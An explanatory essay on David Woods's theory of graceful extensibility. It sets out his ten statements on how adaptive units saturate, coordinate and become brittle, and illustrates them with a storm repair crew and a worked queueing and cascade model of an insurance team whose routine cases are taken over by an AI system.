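# Graceful extensibility: how networks of people and automated units reach their limits

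## Limits, brittleness and the meanings of resilience

Resilience engineering is a branch of safety research that studies how complex systems, meaning people together with their equipment and procedures, cope with events that nobody planned for. The field dates from October 2004, when fourteen researchers met for a first symposium in Söderköping, Sweden. Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and Nancy Leveson edited its founding book two years later. Researchers have since worked in hospitals, aviation, railways, power plants and space mission control, and with the engineers who keep large internet services running. *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* (2011) gives a working definition of a resilient system as one that can adjust how it functions before, during or after a disturbance to keep performing as required.

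Older approaches to safety mostly start from a list of hazards. Analysts estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do, then look for a barrier against it. Resilience engineers accept that this work is necessary but expect any list to miss some failures, so they also ask what reserves a system has for events nobody anticipated. Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, developed one answer, the theory of graceful extensibility, which he published in 2018 as ten statements. According to the theory, every adaptive system can adapt only so far, events will eventually push it past that limit, and its survival then depends on whether it can extend its capacity to adapt.

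### Steady improvement and sudden collapse

The theory starts from a pattern Woods (2018) describes in *Resilience is a Verb*, in which industries keep improving on many indicators yet still suffer large, abrupt failures that baffle the people in charge. In one example, from a lecture by Woods (2019), the Toronto Stock Exchange and three other Canadian markets all went down on the same day in April 2018, and trouble persisted three days later. Several airlines have also lost the ability to manage their flights after a failure in their computer services. Woods attributes both the improvement and the collapses to organisations tuning themselves for the conditions they know, which leaves them more exposed to unfamiliar ones.

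A mathematical model shows how this can happen. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, imagine a forest on a grid of 32 by 32 squares, each of which holds a tree or stands empty. A spark lands somewhere. If it hits a tree, the fire spreads to every tree connected to that one through adjacent squares. The yield Y is the density of trees left standing on average:

Y = ρ − ⟨f⟩

Here ρ is the share of squares with trees and ⟨f⟩ is the average share that burns. When trees are placed at random, the yield starts to fall beyond a critical density, because a single connected mass of trees then spans the forest. A designer who knows where sparks tend to land can get a much higher yield by leaving lines of squares empty as firebreaks. Carlson and Doyle reached yields above 0.9 by adding trees one at a time, always on the square that most improved the expected yield.

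The resulting forest has many firebreaks where sparks are common and large unbroken stands where they are rare. A single tree growing in a firebreak can let a fire spread to the next stand. The forest is also vulnerable to changes in where sparks fall. If they begin to land evenly across the forest, they most often hit the large stands, which cover the most ground. In one version of the model, the frequency of a fire then rises in proportion to its size. A randomly planted forest has neither weakness, but it loses far more trees when sparks fall in the expected pattern.

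Carlson and Doyle stress that the model represents no specific real system, and it cannot be used to estimate how common this kind of fragility is among hospitals or railways. Designers can reduce the fragility somewhat by accepting fewer trees than the peak yield. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, a reply to their work, builds risk aversion into the design itself and shows that this makes disastrously large fires much rarer.

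Efficient systems fail less often than their exposure would suggest because, according to Woods, people prevent failures. Plans, procedures and automation never cover everything that happens, and people in certain roles fill the gaps every day. He calls this "SNAFU catching", after the wartime soldiers' acronym for "situation normal, all fouled up". Skilled people do it so smoothly that the work looks easy, and managers at a distance may not see it. When a surprise isn't caught, managers tend to blame somebody for departing from procedure and to tighten the rules, which in Woods's view removes the initiative that had kept the system going.

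In the abstract of a lecture to control engineers, Woods presents it as a repeated empirical finding that systems as designed are more brittle than their stakeholders realise, but fail less often because people adapt. The support comes largely from case studies. The claim is also hard to test by counting surprises, because one that somebody catches early may leave no record.

### Four senses of resilience

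Much of the argument about resilience is over what the word means. Mentges, Halekotte and colleagues (2023), in *A resilience glossary shaped by context*, mention an earlier review that compared 251 definitions. Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience*, sorted the word's uses into four groups.

Some people use resilience to mean rebound, the return to normal after a shock. For a power company, this is how quickly it restores electricity. Others mean robustness, the ability to absorb a wider range of disturbances without losing performance, as when the company puts up stronger poles. Woods's work concerns graceful extensibility, a system's ability to extend its capacity to adapt when surprises challenge its limits. A fourth meaning is architectures for sustained adaptability, which are ways of arranging a whole network so that it can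 keep adapting through many cycles of change in its technology, customers and climate.

Robustness and graceful extensibility are easy to confuse, but a system can have plenty of one and little of the other. In slides published by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), Woods describes robustness as adjusting the range of cases a system handles well to cover disturbances its designers have modelled. Suppose the power company replaces its poles with steel ones that withstand winds of 150 kilometres an hour. This moves the company's limit outwards but does not remove it. The stronger poles do not determine how the company will respond when winds reach 170 kilometres an hour or a flood washes out the footings. It may even respond worse than before if it closed a repair depot to pay for the poles.

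In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016), Woods defines brittleness as a rapid fall or collapse in performance when events push a system beyond its boundaries. A boundary is a zone of transition, which may be sharp or blurred and which moves as conditions change. People easily become overconfident about where it lies.

This vocabulary is far from standard. Mentges and colleagues treat graceful extensibility as one component of adaptive capacity, by which they mean mainly the learning that happens between disruptions. Woods uses the term for a readiness that people can draw on during a disruption. In April 2021, Mentges and colleagues searched a large index of scientific articles for "resilience" together with "brittle" and found 64 results, all but three from materials science, construction mechanics or ecology. Anyone looking for evidence on Woods's theory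 therefore has to search for other terms as well.

### A repair crew in a growing storm

In an invented example, a power company keeps a repair crew with three trucks in a rural district, and each truck can mend one fallen line an hour. The crew is an *adaptive unit*, which is anything that can adjust its behaviour to changing demands. Each crew member, the control room, the whole company and an automatic switch that reroutes current around a broken line are also adaptive units. The crew's *adaptive capacity* is its potential to change what it does when events change. This includes the trucks, but also skills, local knowledge, phone numbers and the authority to depart from the plan, all of which must be in place before a storm.

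On an ordinary evening, one line comes down every hour. One truck deals with it and two stand ready. Those two are the crew's *capacity for maneuver*, the part of its adaptive capacity that is still unused. When the wind rises, two lines an hour are coming down by eight o'clock and three by nine, when every truck is out. The crew has now reached *saturation*, which means that current demands have used up its capacity for maneuver. Customers don't notice any change because the crew is still repairing lines as fast as they fall.

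*Risk of saturation* compares remaining capacity with what present and coming demands will need. At eight o'clock, with one truck free and worse weather forecast, the risk was already high.

By ten o'clock, four lines an hour are coming down. Fallen trees block the roads, so each repair takes an hour and a half. The three trucks can now mend only two lines an hour, and the backlog grows by two every hour. The storm is somewhat worse than it was at nine, and the crew has gone from having no backlog to having one it cannot stop from growing. This is *brittleness*. Woods describes running out of responses in this way as one of three patterns of breakdown.

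A crew with more graceful extensibility would have acted at eight. Its leader would have called in off-duty workers and borrowed two trucks from the next district. With five trucks on blocked roads, the crew could still mend only a little over three lines an hour, so she would also have put the hospital first and left single farmhouses for the morning. Woods describes extension in similar terms, as a shift to a different way of operating with new resources, relationships and priorities. He concludes from studies of urban firefighting that a commander who waits until the need for help is definite has asked too late, and that it is worth keeping a reserve.

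The crew in the next district is a *neighbour*, a unit whose actions can enlarge or reduce another unit's capacity for maneuver. When it lends two trucks, it gives up some of its own reserve even though the same storm is heading its way. Woods uses the term reciprocity for a unit's willingness to give from limited resources now and trust that others will help it later. The neighbour could also make things worse, for instance by taking the only crane in the region for a job that could have waited.

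Around midnight a worker finds that a line is still live although the control room has disconnected it. A farmer's generator is feeding current back into it, which the crew's procedure does not allow for. This is a *surprise* in Woods's sense, an event near or outside the limits of what a unit's plans, training or model allow for. An event does not have to be rare to be a surprise. If half the farms in the district own generators, the same thing may happen in every storm and will remain a surprise until the crew revises its procedure. This limit also differs from the shortage of trucks, because ten more trucks with the same procedure would not help. The live line is outside the crew's *competence envelope*, the range of cases that it can handle well.

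Woods has also proposed a more practical definition of brittleness as too little graceful extensibility to manage the risk of saturation. Since he defines graceful extensibility as the opposite of brittleness, each definition depends on the other. They can be tested only where someone can measure the remaining capacity separately, which is easy enough for trucks but much harder for a control room operator's attention.

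### Where the term comes from

Woods formed the term "graceful extensibility" by blending two older ones, "graceful degradation" and "software extensibility". In engineering, a system degrades gracefully if it loses performance slowly instead of abruptly when a disruption exceeds what it can cope with. A typical example is a switch to a safe operating mode. Software is extensible if programmers design it from the start so that they or others can later add functions that nobody can yet specify, without rebuilding the program.

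The comparison with materials is older than Woods's theory. In *Brittle System Analysis*, Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh defined a system's brittleness as the ratio of its hardness to its ductility, and likened graceful degradation to the way a ductile material deforms before it breaks. For them the alternative to sudden collapse is gradual decline, but Woods also wants the system to find a way to keep meeting its most important goals beyond its usual limits. In the Increment interview *Dr. David D. Woods*, he places the "gracefully degrading mode" under robustness, as a way to keep working under a threat that people already understand.

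In the repair crew's district, a prepared list of villages to disconnect first would be graceful degradation, while borrowing trucks and working out a new check for live lines would be extension. The two can overlap, since leaving the farmhouses until morning gives up some service but also frees trucks for whatever comes next. It seems most useful to ask whether a sacrifice merely follows the plan for a known threat or frees resources for something the plan left out.

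Some recent technical work has returned towards the older meaning. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026), which concerns AI agents that act through a body such as a robot's, treats graceful extensibility as a curve of operating margin against the severity of stress, M(λ), and uses the highest stress at which the agent still performs acceptably as its indicator. That limit is useful to know, but in Woods's terms the approach locates a boundary and describes the decline around it. It does not separately record whether the agent found a new way of working once it reached the boundary.

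Graceful extensibility is also confused with antifragility, Nassim Taleb's word for systems that benefit from stress. A reader of the software blog Surfing Complexity argued in a comment that the two ideas are exactly the same. Mentges and colleagues separate them because an antifragile system improves its performance under stress, while graceful extensibility requires only that the system keep adapting and functioning. The repair crew could show graceful extensibility without being antifragile if it got through the night exhausted and no better prepared for the next one.

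### Machines among the units

The post on Surfing Complexity argues that whether a system failed or adapted can depend on where its boundary is drawn. When an internet service meets a failure that its designers never considered, alarms go off and engineers improvise a repair. The hardware and software failed, but the larger system that includes the engineers adapted. The post adds that nobody can write software that adapts to a novel failure in this way, or companies would not need engineers on call. That is a fair description of conventional programs, but whether it holds for AI components is an empirical question.

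Suppose the power company installs an automated system that isolates broken lines and restores supply to most customers within seconds, faster than any crew could. It works from a map of the network and a set of sensor readings, neither of which includes farm generators. The district is better off on most nights, but on the worst nights much depends on how many trucks the company has kept, whether anyone can see that the automated system is running out of options, and whether the crew can take over a situation it has not been following. The theory of graceful extensibility covers both people and machines, so it ought to help explain what changes when some of the units in a network are machines that handle a limited range of cases very well.

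## The theory: two assumptions and ten statements

Woods wanted to explain why some systems achieve sustained adaptability, the last of his four senses of resilience, while others adapt well once and collapse when conditions change again. His 2018 paper lists six requirements for any theory that explains this. *Plus c’est la même chose, plus ça change* (2021), a post on Surfing Complexity, quotes the fourth, that a unit of any size needs a way to "adjust how it adapts". The repair crew adapts when it sends out a second truck, and it adjusts how it adapts when, after a bad storm, it changes its rule for when to call the next district.

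The theory assumes that resources such as time, staff, energy and attention are always finite, and that change never stops. *There is no escape from the adaptive universe*, from the same blog, says that nobody disputes either assumption. Software teams still keep telling themselves they will build the next version properly, even though they will be just as short of time and the world will change again. Neither assumption is specific to people, and Woods intends the theory to hold for adaptive units at every scale, from cells to companies.

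Woods derives ten statements, numbered S1 to S10, from these assumptions and calls them "proto-theorems". A theorem is proved from stated axioms, using terms with exact definitions. Most of Woods's statements have the form of a theorem, a premise followed by "therefore", but he argues for all ten in prose and asks for further empirical testing. He offers no formal proof, as he in effect concedes with the prefix "proto-", so each "therefore" needs to be checked separately.

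### Managing the risk of saturation

The first three statements concern a single unit. According to S1, every unit's adaptive capacity is finite, so every unit has a boundary. Woods takes this directly from the assumption of finite resources, since adapting always uses some of them. During an outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, a file doubled in size and exceeded a limit in the software that read it, and the software failed. *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* treats this failure as a typical case of saturation.

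S2 adds that events will keep falling near or outside the boundary, and that a unit with no response to them is brittle. The reasoning is that a unit fits its plans and skills to the world it has known, and that world then changes. In the interview with Increment, Woods gives the example of hospitals early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Existing guidelines favoured an aggressive response to low blood oxygen, but doctors facing a new disease had to ask whether it was right to put patients on ventilators quickly.

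If every unit can run out of capacity, each one needs some way to extend it (S3). Woods also expects staying in control to take more effort as capacity for maneuver shrinks. Oddly Influenced's *Resilience engineering with Lorin Hochstein*, a podcast interview with a software engineer, has an example from Netflix. Corrupted data forced engineers to redeploy a very large number of services, but their tools could redeploy only one at a time. They gathered in a room, listed the services in a shared spreadsheet and divided up the work of contacting the services' owners.

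A unit that cannot extend itself in time risks *decompensation*, in which it offsets a growing disturbance until its responses run out and then fails quickly. Hochstein gives the example of a cloud service that adds computing power automatically as traffic grows. Users notice nothing until the service reaches the maximum computing power it is allowed to add. It then either turns some requests away or stops responding altogether.

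### Networks of units

The next three statements concern units that depend on one another. According to S4, no single unit can have enough range to manage its risk of saturation alone, so units have to coordinate. Woods bases this on the limits in S1 and the continuing surprises in S2. Brian Marick, the podcast's host, describes a truck full of cattle overturning near the university veterinary school where his wife worked. The staff couldn't move so many animals themselves, so they phoned local farmers, who came with their own small trailers.

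Under S5, neighbours can monitor a unit that is running short and can extend or constrict its capacity. The argument is that interdependent units share staff, equipment and information, so one unit's choices change what the others can do. How far a group of units can stretch therefore depends on what the neighbours do when a unit nears its limit. Cook and Long (2021), in *Building and Revising Adaptive Capacity Sharing for Technical Incident Response*, studied a technical organisation that drew extra people from other units to handle anomalies. They concluded that sharing capacity this way let the organisation scale its response to events of unpredictable severity.

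Neighbours can also do harm while performing their own jobs well. A hospital ward that keeps its last bed free for its own next admission may leave the emergency department with a patient it cannot move. Woods calls this pattern *working at cross-purposes*, meaning behaviour that is adaptive locally but maladaptive for the whole. It is the second of his three patterns of breakdown, after decompensation.

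S6 concerns the pressure that units put on one another. When a unit pursues its own goals, it changes the pressures on its neighbours, which then look for a better compromise among goals such as speed, cost and safety. They have to compromise because resources are finite, and the best compromise keeps shifting as conditions change. A deadline, for example, can change the compromise people are willing to make. Marick recalls that when companies still shipped software about once a year, developers close to a deadline would dismiss testers' bug reports with "works on my machine".

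### Base capacity, local views and wrong models

The last four statements describe constraints that units have to work around. In S7, Woods observes that a unit performs differently near saturation than far from it, and infers that it needs two forms of adaptive capacity. *Base adaptive capacity* serves it on ordinary days, and *extended adaptive capacity* serves it near saturation. A unit far from its limit improves by delivering the same performance with fewer resources, while a unit near its limit improves by getting more performance out of the resources it has. The two capacities compete because they draw on the same budget. If the power company sells one of the crew's three trucks, it saves money on ordinary evenings but leaves the crew with only two trucks in a storm.

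Every unit has a particular place in its network and is responsible for particular goals. According to S8, no location is therefore best, and none gives a view of everything. The control room can see which lines are dead across the district but not the tree lying across the road, while the crew can see the tree but doesn't know how many lines are down ten kilometres away.

S9 extends the point from location to perspective. Any point of view reveals some things and hides others, and units can overcome this only by shifting between perspectives and comparing them. Hochstein describes a Netflix incident in which a bug raised the share of user requests recorded in detail from 0.1 per cent to about 100 per cent. The extra work overloaded the processors, and as a side effect the network had to resend an unusual amount of data. Some engineers were convinced that the network was at fault and wanted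 to call in the cloud provider.

According to the final statement, S10, a unit's model of its own and others' capacity never fully matches the real capacity, so miscalibration is normal and units have to keep correcting it. Woods expects that units will tend to underestimate demands and overestimate what they can handle. When a unit stops correcting its model, it gets stuck in an outdated approach, which is Woods's third pattern of breakdown. He cites the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Under pressure to keep flying, NASA discounted evidence that it was operating well outside its boundaries.

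### How much follows from the assumptions

The ten statements differ in how firmly the two assumptions support them.

| Statement | Standing | What it needs besides the two assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| S1: every unit has limits | Follows | Adapting uses resources |
| S2: surprises continue | Needs an extra premise | Change does not stay within the unit's range |
| S3: units need a way to extend | Needs an extra premise | The unit itself has to survive |
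| S4: no unit suffices alone, so units must coordinate | First half follows from S1 and S2; second half needs an extra premise | Neighbours have capacity to spare when it matters |
| S5: neighbours extend or constrict capacity | Empirical generalisation | Evidence that neighbours notice and respond |
| S6: pressure shifts compromises | Empirical generalisation | Evidence on how units respond to pressure |
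| S7: base and extended capacity differ and compete | Partly empirical, partly needs an extra premise | Evidence of the difference; no waste left to cut |
| S8: no location is best | Follows for an all-seeing location | Observing takes time and resources |
| S9: comparing perspectives overcomes their limits | First half follows; second half is empirical | Evidence that the perspectives do not share a blind spot |
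| S10: miscalibration is normal | Follows in part; the direction of error is empirical | Models lag behind change; evidence of overconfidence |

The gap in S2 matters most because much of what follows builds on S2. The temperature in a wine cellar could change every hour for a century without leaving the range its thermostat can handle. Continuing change guarantees surprises only if it eventually exceeds whatever range a unit has. In an online course that preceded the 2018 paper, Woods listed surprise as a third basic property alongside finite resources and change. *There is no escape from the adaptive universe*, which reports this, treats surprise as a consequence of the other two. The wine cellar example suggests that the earlier version was logically safer.

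A reason to expect the missing premise to hold for organisations is Woods's observation that leaders use improvements to make a system do more, faster and in more complicated ways. Demand then grows to fill whatever margin the improvement created. This generalisation concerns ambitious organisations in competitive settings and does not apply to the cellar.

S3 describes what a unit needs to survive, but some units don't need to survive. Operators of large internet services often let a failing copy of a program crash and replace it with a fresh one. The copy can't extend its own capacity, but the service continues. S3 is therefore more convincing for a whole system that has to last than for each of its parts. Likewise, a machine may not need to extend its own capacity if something next to it reliably can.

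The argument for S4 proves more than Woods needs, because it applies to networks as well as to single units. If every unit has limits and events will eventually exceed any limit, no unit can manage alone. But a network is itself a unit at a larger scale, so events will eventually exceed its limits too. Three hospitals have more beds than one, but a bad enough epidemic will fill all three. Coordination can therefore delay saturation but not prevent it. It helps more when the units run out at different times and for different reasons. Ten copies of the power company's automated system, all using the same map, would misjudge a line with a farm generator on it in the same way.

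As for S7, finite resources force a trade-off between base and extended capacity only on a unit that already uses its resources well. A crew with unreliable radios can buy better ones and improve both on ordinary evenings and in storms. Once it has made every such improvement, any further gain in base capacity reduces its extended capacity.

Because the statements have such different bases, evidence for one gives little support to the others. A study that finds managers overconfident about their reserves supports S10, but does not show whether neighbours helped or whether cost-cutting had used up the reserves. S1 is so general that it is hard to imagine a finding against it. Whether field researchers can test the more specific statements is a separate question.

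### Why a neighbour would help

According to S5, neighbours can extend the capacity of a unit in trouble, but the two assumptions don't explain why they would. Woods acknowledges that the helper gives up part of its reserve and has to manage the extra workload, when it could instead concentrate on the targets its managers have set for it alone. His explanation is reciprocity, for which he cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom.

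Ostrom studied how fishers, farmers and herders share a resource without exhausting it. In the 2003 chapter that Woods cites, she links reciprocity to trust and reputation. People who return favours become known for it, which makes others more willing to risk helping them. The help they receive gives them a reason to protect their reputation.

A simple calculation, which is not part of Woods's theory, shows when lending pays. Let c be what the helper loses now, b what it would gain from similar help in a later emergency, and p the chance that it will need that help and get it. Counting only one later emergency, a self-interested unit should help if

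p × b > c

Suppose that lending two trucks tonight would add 400 customer-hours to the next district's outages, and that borrowing two during a bad storm of its own would cut them by 2,000. The district should lend the trucks if p is above 20 per cent. If tonight's storm is about to reach that district too, lending might add 1,500 customer-hours, and p would have to exceed 75 per cent. Reciprocity is weakest when neighbours approach saturation together, which is also when each most needs help.

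Ostrom's mechanism raises p, because a district with a good reputation can count on borrowing trucks in return. Managers can easily work against it. If a supervisor's bonus depends only on local outage times, lending trucks is sure to bring a loss this month, while any return comes later and may go to a successor. Woods argues that this kind of pressure to comply with narrow roles makes units less willing to help each other and the whole system more brittle.

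Ostrom's work is about people who deal with one another repeatedly and can see who keeps their word. That describes neighbouring repair crews and hospital wards fairly well, but it describes software services run by different companies less well, and cells do not trust one another. Reciprocity can explain why some human units behave as S5 requires, but a theory meant to apply at every scale also needs other mechanisms.

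### A comparison with Doyle's mathematics

John Doyle, a control theorist at Caltech who helped develop the forest-fire model, calls the pattern it shows "robust yet fragile." Woods cites the model to support his own account of brittleness, which, unlike Doyle's work, is not expressed in equations.

One of them is a result that the engineer Hendrik Bode published in 1945 and Doyle later used to explain fragility in technology and biology. It concerns feedback, as in a car's cruise control, which measures the speed and adjusts the engine to correct it. Let S(ω) be the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω. A value of 0.5 means that feedback halves the disturbance, and 2 means that it doubles it. For a broad class of systems,

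∫ ln |S(ω)| dω = 0

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero to infinity. The logarithm is negative where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two areas must cancel. If a controller halves disturbances over a band 10 units wide, it has to amplify others. Spread evenly over a band 20 units wide, the amplification is about 41 per cent. Squeezed into a band 5 units wide, it is fourfold. A cruise control that holds the speed very steady on long hills will overreact to some faster disturbances.

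Bode's result has a proof and explicit conditions. The system must be linear, meaning that twice the disturbance produces twice the response. Its open control loop must be stable and must respond weakly enough to very fast disturbances. If the open loop is unstable, the right-hand side is greater than zero, and the closed loop must amplify some disturbances even more. An engineer can calculate this increase before building anything.

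S7 has a similar form, since raising base capacity reduces extended capacity, but Woods identifies no quantity that stays constant. A hospital director who wants to cut costs by 5 per cent can learn from the theory that the saving may bring a hidden loss of extended capacity, but not how large the loss would be. Some engineers have since defined capacity for maneuver numerically for aircraft controls, though not for hospitals.

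The mathematics also leaves out much of what interests Woods. In a linear system the controller can always push twice as hard against a disturbance twice as large, so it never saturates. Bode's equation therefore describes trade-offs within a system's limits, whereas Woods studies what happens when a system reaches them. The forest-fire model includes sudden large losses, but its designer places all the firebreaks in advance and nobody fights the fires. It can show how optimisation creates brittleness, but not how a unit stretches once trouble has started.

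The agreement between the two bodies of work is not fully independent evidence, because the researchers know one another's ideas well. *Outmaneuvering Complexity in Worlds of Surprise* (Alderson, 2019) presents a set of fundamental trade-offs as the product of long collaborations with both Doyle and Woods.

### What the theory requires of a machine

Machines count as adaptive units, and Woods regards even an ordinary control system as a simple adaptive system. In a 2021 lecture abstract, *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods argues that all adaptive systems at all scales must have graceful extensibility, and criticizes developers of automated systems for consistently ignoring this. In an earlier essay, Woods calls SNAFU catching a fundamentally human capability, however much technology assists it.

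These texts treat machines as adaptive units that have base capacity but little or no extended capacity of their own. This is a judgement about the automation that existed when Woods wrote, and it may not hold for newer AI systems. The ten statements do not imply it, because their requirements apply to any unit, however it is built.

S3 requires a unit to detect that it is approaching its limit. This is fairly easy when the limit is a quantity. For example, a cloud service that adds servers automatically can compare the number in use with the maximum. Limits of competence are much harder to detect. When a farm generator feeds current into a line that the power company's automated system has mapped as dead, the system has plenty of computing power to spare, and its sensor readings match its map. To detect the problem, it would need some sign that this case differs from those for which the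 map is valid.

Detection is of little use unless the machine reports the result. S5 depends on neighbours seeing that a unit is in difficulty, and Woods expects them to notice this from signs of growing effort. A human crew shows strain in ways that colleagues recognise, such as clipped radio messages and postponed jobs. Software may respond as smoothly at 95 per cent of its capacity as at 20 per cent, so its designers have to build in a signal that comes early enough for neighbours to act on it.

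S5 also applies when the machine is the neighbour. On a stormy night the automated system could leave some lines switched off because the repair crew is working near them, even though reconnecting them would restore supply to more homes. To leave them off, it would need information about the crew's situation and permission to do worse on its own target. A system designed only to minimise outage time will reconnect the lines. Ostrom's mechanism does not help much here, because a conventional controller has no reputation to protect and expects nothing in return. Its designers have to decide in advance when it should give way, or let the crew ask it to.

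The last requirement comes from S10, under which a unit has to keep correcting its model of what it can do. The makers of the automated system may have described its limits accurately when they installed it, but every farm that later buys a generator makes that description less accurate, even if the system itself stays the same. The machine or the people who maintain it have to record the cases in which it went wrong or nearly did, and revise its stated limits. Adding a component to monitor those limits does not solve the problem, because that component's own model can also go out of date. By the reasoning of S9, the check has to include a unit with a different view of the situation, such as a worker who tests the line before touching it.

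## A worked model of saturation when a machine takes the routine cases

The theory of graceful extensibility doesn't specify how many people a company should keep once a machine does most of the work. A small example shows what that number depends on. Its figures are made up, so it illustrates a mechanism and is not evidence about any real team.

Ten people at an insurance company handle 100 cases an hour, of which 10 per cent are hard. An ordinary case takes one person five minutes. A hard case takes 1.5 times as long, or seven and a half minutes. The work adds up to 525 minutes an hour (90 × 5 + 10 × 7.5). Ten people supply 600 minutes, so they run at 87.5 per cent of capacity. After a storm causes unusual kinds of damage, the team still receives 100 cases an hour, but 25 per cent of them are hard, and it runs at about 94 per cent of capacity.

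Now suppose the company installs an AI system that settles every ordinary case and passes every hard one to a person. It keeps two of the ten people. On a normal day they have 75 minutes of work an hour and 120 minutes of capacity, a load of 62.5 per cent, so a manager might well think they have too little to do. When the storm comes, their load rises to 156 per cent. They clear 16 cases an hour while 25 arrive, so the backlog grows by nine an hour, even though the company receives no more cases than before.

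The ten people would have coped because they were already spending five minutes on each case that turned hard, and the change added only two and a half minutes to each. For the two people, each such case is entirely new work. The storm raises the original team's workload by 7 per cent and the remaining pair's by 150 per cent.

| | Ten people, no machine | Two people and the machine |
|---|---|---|
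| Load with 10% hard cases | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Load with 25% hard cases | 94% | 156% |
| Share of hard cases at which the people saturate | 40% | 16% |
| Cases an hour at which they saturate, with 10% hard | 114 | 160 |

The machine makes the team much safer against a surge of the usual kinds of case, but much more vulnerable to a change in the mix. The load of 62.5 per cent shows how busy the two people are now, but not how fast their load would rise if more cases fell outside the machine's competence envelope.

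### Why delay climbs before the limit

Cases don't arrive evenly, so a queue forms well before a team reaches 100 per cent. After a busy quarter of an hour, a team at 94 per cent has only 6 per cent of its time free for catching up. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, treat a team working with AI as a single server with a queue in front of it. The average wait W is then

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × s

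Here ρ is the load, c measures how much handling times vary, and s is the average time the team takes to clear a case. The first factor is 1.7 at a load of 62.5 per cent, 7 at 87.5 per cent and 15 at 94 per cent. It grows without limit as the load approaches 100 per cent.

For several people sharing one queue, *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, uses a formula that goes back to the telephone engineer A. K. Erlang:

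W = P/(nμ − λ)

There are n people who each clear μ cases an hour, λ cases arrive each hour, and P is the probability that a new case has to wait at all. With random arrivals and randomly varying handling times, the formula gives these waits for the two people in the example:

| Hard cases arriving per hour | Load | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62.5% | 4.8 minutes |
| 12 | 75% | 9.6 minutes |
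| 14 | 87.5% | 24.5 minutes |
| 15 | 94% | 54 minutes |
| 16 | 100% | grows without limit |

The last five cases an hour add far more delay than the first ten. Delay also depends on team size. Ten people at 94 per cent utilisation would keep a case waiting only about seven minutes, because someone in a large team is usually about to finish. A team that automation has shrunk therefore needs a larger share of free time to give the same service, so its old utilisation target will be too high.

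Recovery is slow as well. If the storm lasts four hours, the two people have 36 cases waiting when it ends. They then clear six more cases an hour than arrive, so they need another six hours to catch up.

### Help from neighbouring teams

Suppose the company has five such teams, each with two people and a machine, and the storm hits one region. The other four teams can each take six more cases an hour, or 24 in total, and the overloaded team needs to pass on only nine. If the five teams share the work evenly, they all run at 81 per cent of capacity.

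Storms in two regions would use up the margin, because 80 hard cases would arrive each hour and the five teams together can clear exactly 80. They would have no capacity left to work through a backlog. Helpers may also be slower with unfamiliar work. The four helping teams have 180 spare minutes an hour between them, or 20 minutes for each of the nine cases, so the arrangement fails if a neighbour's case takes them more than about 2.7 times as long as one of their own.

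Perry and Whitt (2013), in *Achieving Rapid Recovery in an Overload Control for Large-Scale Service Systems*, studied this problem for two call centres that take each other's calls during unexpected overloads. Their control starts sending calls across when the ratio of the two queue lengths passes a threshold, and it allows help in only one direction at a time. They found that it also needs a rule for stopping, because without one the centres recover slowly after the overload ends or shifts from one centre to the other. In simulations where agents were much slower with the other centre's callers, badly chosen thresholds made the system swing back and forth inefficiently after demand had returned to normal, which Woods would call working at cross-purposes.

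Help also depends on some team having spare capacity. *A Fluid Limit for an Overloaded X Model* (2010), which analyses an earlier version of the same control, notes that sharing may not be desirable when both systems are overloaded. This could happen at the insurance company without a storm. Suppose all five teams use the same AI model, and garages across the country adopt a new form of invoice that the model cannot read. If each team then gets 25 hard cases an hour, 125 arrive in total, but the teams can clear only 80. No team has capacity to help another, and the total backlog grows by 45 cases an hour.

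A shared model can cause this even if each team has no more bad days than before. Suppose each of five teams has a bad day 10 per cent of the time. If the causes are independent, three or more teams have a bad day on fewer than 1 per cent of days. If the cause is always a weakness in the shared model, all five do on 10 per cent of days. A manager who looks at only one team's record can't tell the two cases apart.

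### How shed load spreads

So far the overloaded team has passed on only the cases it could not handle. Many models of cascading failure assume instead that an overloaded unit stops working and all its load moves elsewhere. In a standard one, Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, give each unit a capacity C in proportion to its normal load L:

C = (1 + α)L

The tolerance α is the unit's relative margin. It is 0.6 for the two-person team, which can clear 16 cases and normally gets ten, and 0.14 for the original ten people. Motter and Lai simulated networks of about 5,000 units in which a few carried far more load than the rest. With α at 0.2, removing the most heavily loaded unit disabled or cut off more than 60 per cent of the network. In networks where every unit had the same number of links, removing one unit did not set off a cascade even with α at 0.05.

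Five equal teams can still all fail, because in such a small group one failure puts a lot of load on each survivor. If the team in the storm closes its queue and sends all 25 cases to the other four, each gets 6.25 on top of its usual ten, making 16.25, just over the 16 it can clear. Under Motter and Lai's rule, all four would fail too. If the first team had kept working and passed on only its excess, the whole company could have carried on at 81 per cent of its capacity.

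The rule is too harsh for people. A team that is over its limit by a quarter of a case an hour takes four hours to fall one case behind, so it has time to respond. The rule is more realistic for power lines that disconnect automatically or software that crashes when it exceeds a limit.

The number of neighbours that receive the load also matters. *Stochastic Load-Redistribution Model for Cascading Failure Propagation* (2009) covers everything from spreading the load over all other units to giving it to a single one. If the team in the storm sends its nine excess cases to one neighbour, that neighbour has 19 and must pass three of them on. The next team can absorb those, but two teams are now saturated when none had to be.

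Another model, by the engineer Ian Dobson and colleagues, adds a fixed load to every surviving power line each time one fails. As *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016) explains, the failures then multiply roughly like the generations of a family tree. Let r be the average number of further failures that each failure causes directly. In a large network with r below 1, the average cascade has 1/(1 − r) failures, counting the first, which is two when r is 0.5 and ten when r is 0.9. At r = 1, cascades can reach almost any size. Near this critical point, a small loss of margin therefore makes cascades much larger, just as it makes waiting times much longer.

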